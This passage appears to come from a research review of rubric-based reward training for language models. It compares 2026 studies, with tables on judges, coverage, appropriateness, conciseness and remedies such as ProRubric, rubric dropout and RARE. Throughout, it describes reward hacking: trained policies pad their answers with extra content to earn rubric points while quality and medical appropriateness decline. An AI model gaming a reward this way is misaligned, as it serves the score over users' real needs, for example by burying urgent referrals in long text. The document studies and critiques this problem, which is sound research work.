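A better judge doesn't help if the rubric rewards the wrong things. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

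The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives their average scores, along with scores for the same two models on HealthBench conversations.

| | Medical prompts: untrained | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
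| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

No person compared any of these answers. The rubric-free judges also had detailed instructions that favored shorter answers. They had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and they were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The factual score depended on the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long would lose points even if each claim were just as reliable. That may be roughly what happened. As the policy met more of the criteria that require content, its answers contained more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. More false claims may still leave a patient worse off, but the fall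 of 0.85 doesn't mean that the policy became less accurate sentence by sentence.

The rubrics gave the policy an incentive to write more. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's score on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the weights, the improvement added about 13 points to the reward and the decline subtracted 0.2. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

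On HealthBench, the overall score fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder pattern to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where 22.5% of the weight concerns things to avoid. That can't explain the rubric-free scores, because those judges never saw the rubrics and the same policy, trained on RubricHub criteria, was tested in both cases. A likelier reason is that the policy's answers grew less on HealthBench, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

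Overall quality, judged without the rubric, fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the stronger training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Each configuration had only one run, so part of these differences could be luck.

### Coverage and appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an even larger split. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub with a weighted-sum reward, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and *appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user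 wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria. It scored 0.62 on HealthBench's measure of agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria, compared with 0.65 for an average physician. This agreement is high enough to take a 28-point fall seriously, but physicians would still need to confirm the fall on the trained policy's long answers.

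The researchers also asked two rubric-free judges to compare the untrained model with policies trained for four kinds of task. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
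| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained policy and the other almost always preferred the untrained model. A researcher who had used only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on which judge they chose. The same doubt applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, although those three models agreed with one another. The writing results also show that training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, at least according to these judges.

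Mahmoud and colleagues point to missing penalties to explain the damage, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy extras. To support this, its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. A developer could run this test on any rubric before training, without human labels.

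They then trained new policies on the same prompts with different rewards. Each row below is an average over three runs, except the first.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must be met together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
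| One overall score after reading the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method, rewrites the criteria as two to five short descriptions, each with a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It did no better than asking the judge to read the original list and give one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also found that overall ratings beat a weighted sum in medicine.

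The table supports the claim that the weighted sum does harm. But grouping the unchanged criteria recovered only 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and ProRubric recovered 10.8, so the way the points are added leaves more than 60% of the loss unexplained. Missing penalties and judge error could each account for some of the rest. On about a quarter of the consensus criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training, the share rose to nearly half.

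Length alone doesn't seem to explain the drop in appropriateness, since halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. Stopping early wouldn't have helped either. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates, whereas the HealthBench score in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run kept improving until update 200. A rubric that rewards extra content does so from the first update, while false credit spreads gradually as the policy finds more places to earn it.

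One policy in the study was trained only to imitate RubricHub's example answers, without any reward. It reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model, and its HealthBench score was as good as ProRubric's. Each example was the best of six answers according to a rubric score. Picking from six existing answers puts far less optimization pressure on a rubric than hundreds of training updates do, which may be why using the rubric this way did no visible harm. The examples may also just have been good answers to copy. However, imitation lowered scores on two multiple-choice exams by five to six points.

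### Qualities that fall while the total rises

A rising total reward can also hide falling scores on some of the rubric's criteria. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort the criteria for chat prompts into five qualities: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total reward kept rising but communication style stopped improving. Scores on the conciseness criteria, which make up a third of the weight for style, fell steadily.

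Xia and colleagues also removed from each quality's score the part that earlier qualities on the list could predict. The remaining scores for factual reliability and communication style fell clearly during training. This result depends partly on the order of the list, because later qualities have more removed from their scores. The direct score for conciseness is easier to interpret and is consistent with the conciseness ratings in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

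In this case the rubric did include conciseness, the quality that suffered, but its weight was too small to offset the points a longer answer could earn. Adding a missing criterion may therefore achieve little unless it has enough weight to offset what the policy gains by ignoring it.

The policy still did better than the untrained model on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Its win rate rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8%, but too much training then lowered it to an average of 67.4% late in the run. In the medical studies, by contrast, rubric-free judges mostly preferred the untrained model.

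### What the remedies improved

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to make the answers compete on each quality separately. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. If answer $i$ scores $r_{i,d}$ on quality $d$, and the group has mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$, the answer's standing on that quality is

$$A_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

and the reward is the average of these values over all the qualities in the rubric. A quality with one criterion then counts as much as a quality with ten. Averaging the raw scores equally, without dividing by the spread, did worse than the ordinary rubric reward, because the qualities with the widest spread took over.

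For prompts whose rubrics omit whole qualities, they add a score from a reward model trained on preferences, after removing the part of that score that the rubric already predicts. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard. The late average covers updates 400 to 600.

| Training reward | Best | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric total | 70.8% | 67.4% |
| Rubric total, half the criteria dropped at random | 72.7% | 69.5% |
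| Qualities balanced | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| Preference model only | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Preference model plus rubric total | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Qualities balanced, plus what the preference model adds | 81.2% | 79.6% |

Balancing the qualities helped and made answers about 13% shorter at the last checkpoint. But the preference model alone beat every version of the rubric alone, and adding a rubric to it gained only 1 to 2.5 points. Part of this may be because the preference model and the model that judges Arena-Hard reward the same style. On chat, where people have recorded huge numbers of preferences, a developer would at least want to try the preference model first. Medicine and science have no comparable model, and Xia and colleagues didn't test the combination there.

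The second row uses a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. At each update, it leaves out a random share $f$ of the criteria and scores all the answers to a prompt on the ones that remain. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then pays only some of the time. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $i$, minus the average verdict for its group, so that the answer leads its group by $u_i = \sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$ points. If each criterion is dropped independently, the lead has

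$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 3 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of three. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 1.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the second 0.87. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal for the answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as a motivation for dropout but don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

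The trained policies had up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used as a check. Both judges scored the policies using the rubrics of two benchmarks not used in training. The table shows Claude's scores for the largest policy.

| | Best | Late average |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
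| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, answers to the science questions late in training consisted mostly of headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more. On ResearchQA, the best score without dropout is ten points above the late-training average with it. But a developer has to keep paying for a stronger judge to find that moment, and that judge costs about 20 times as much per token.

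Dropout also can't supply a missing criterion. On average it only rescales the gaps between answers' scores, so it still favours whatever the full rubric favours. Yang and colleagues measured success with a better judge's rubric scores, which would rise even if readers liked the answers less. Xia and colleagues found a gain of 2.1 points in the late average on Arena-Hard, which is better evidence that dropout helps with overall quality, but the judge there was also a model.

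*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric as the policy improves. When all the answers to a prompt get full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects training, so RARE has a language model compare the answers and write a replacement. In the best version, the new criterion names a flaw in some of the answers and gives full marks for avoiding it. This partly addresses the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, because nobody has to predict every fault in advance.

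Tian and colleagues tested RARE on scripts for short videos. The untrained model scored 63.7 out of 100. A policy trained with a fixed rubric for each request scored 72.0, averaged over three types of video, and RARE raised this to 75.8. Replacements that rewarded a desirable quality gained only 2.0 points. GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures, and it also wrote the original rubrics and all the replacements, so any bias it has toward certain kinds of scripts would have affected both the reward and the test.

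### Tests with readers and users

Tian and colleagues also had people compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and they report that the preferences support RARE's gain. With 60 pairs, one method has to win at least 39 before the result is unlikely to be chance, so a test of this size can detect only a clear preference. The test also doesn't directly test whether the rubric score tracks human judgment, because it compares RARE with another policy trained on a rubric. Readers could prefer RARE even if both policies had drifted away from what they want.

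A test with 60 pairs of answers would have been enough to check the most worrying result in the medical studies. If doctors preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free judges did, it would win about 47 of the 60 pairs, and the test would have less than a 1% chance of missing the effect. The doctors would need to see the full answers and give an overall preference before seeing any rubric.

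*ProactBench* provides a larger human comparison, but without training a model on the rubric. In 79.9% of 144 comparisons, people preferred the answer that a model had written with the rubric in view. This suggests that the rubric described things people wanted, but it doesn't show how a policy would behave after hundreds of updates that push it toward the easiest way to earn points.

The difference between following a rubric and training on it is also large in Mahmoud and colleagues' data. The panel gave the untrained model a score of 0.75 when the model's instructions included the medical rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 when it couldn't see the rubric. A model can therefore meet most of the criteria if it knows what they are. But users don't supply a rubric with their questions, so the policy has to guess the criteria, and an obvious way to do that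 is to include everything that might be on the list.

Yuanbao Search has tested a rubric reward with real users. Lu and colleagues ran an A/B test, which sent some live traffic to the new system and the rest to the old one, and they report that answer quality improved by 8.52%. That figure doesn't measure how often users preferred the new answers. The overall gain also can't be credited to the rubric alone, because the new system differed from the old one in several ways. Its search model learned from 610 million query-document pairs in the production logs, and its ranking model learned from human labels and existing signals of authority, freshness and quality.

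The rubric reward in Yuanbao also trained a policy that had far fewer ways to exploit it. The policy only picks three to eight documents from a list of about twenty. It can choose documents that look better to the judge than they are, but it can't pad them, add disclaimers or claim that they satisfy the rubric. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a rubric reward would work for a policy that writes the text itself.
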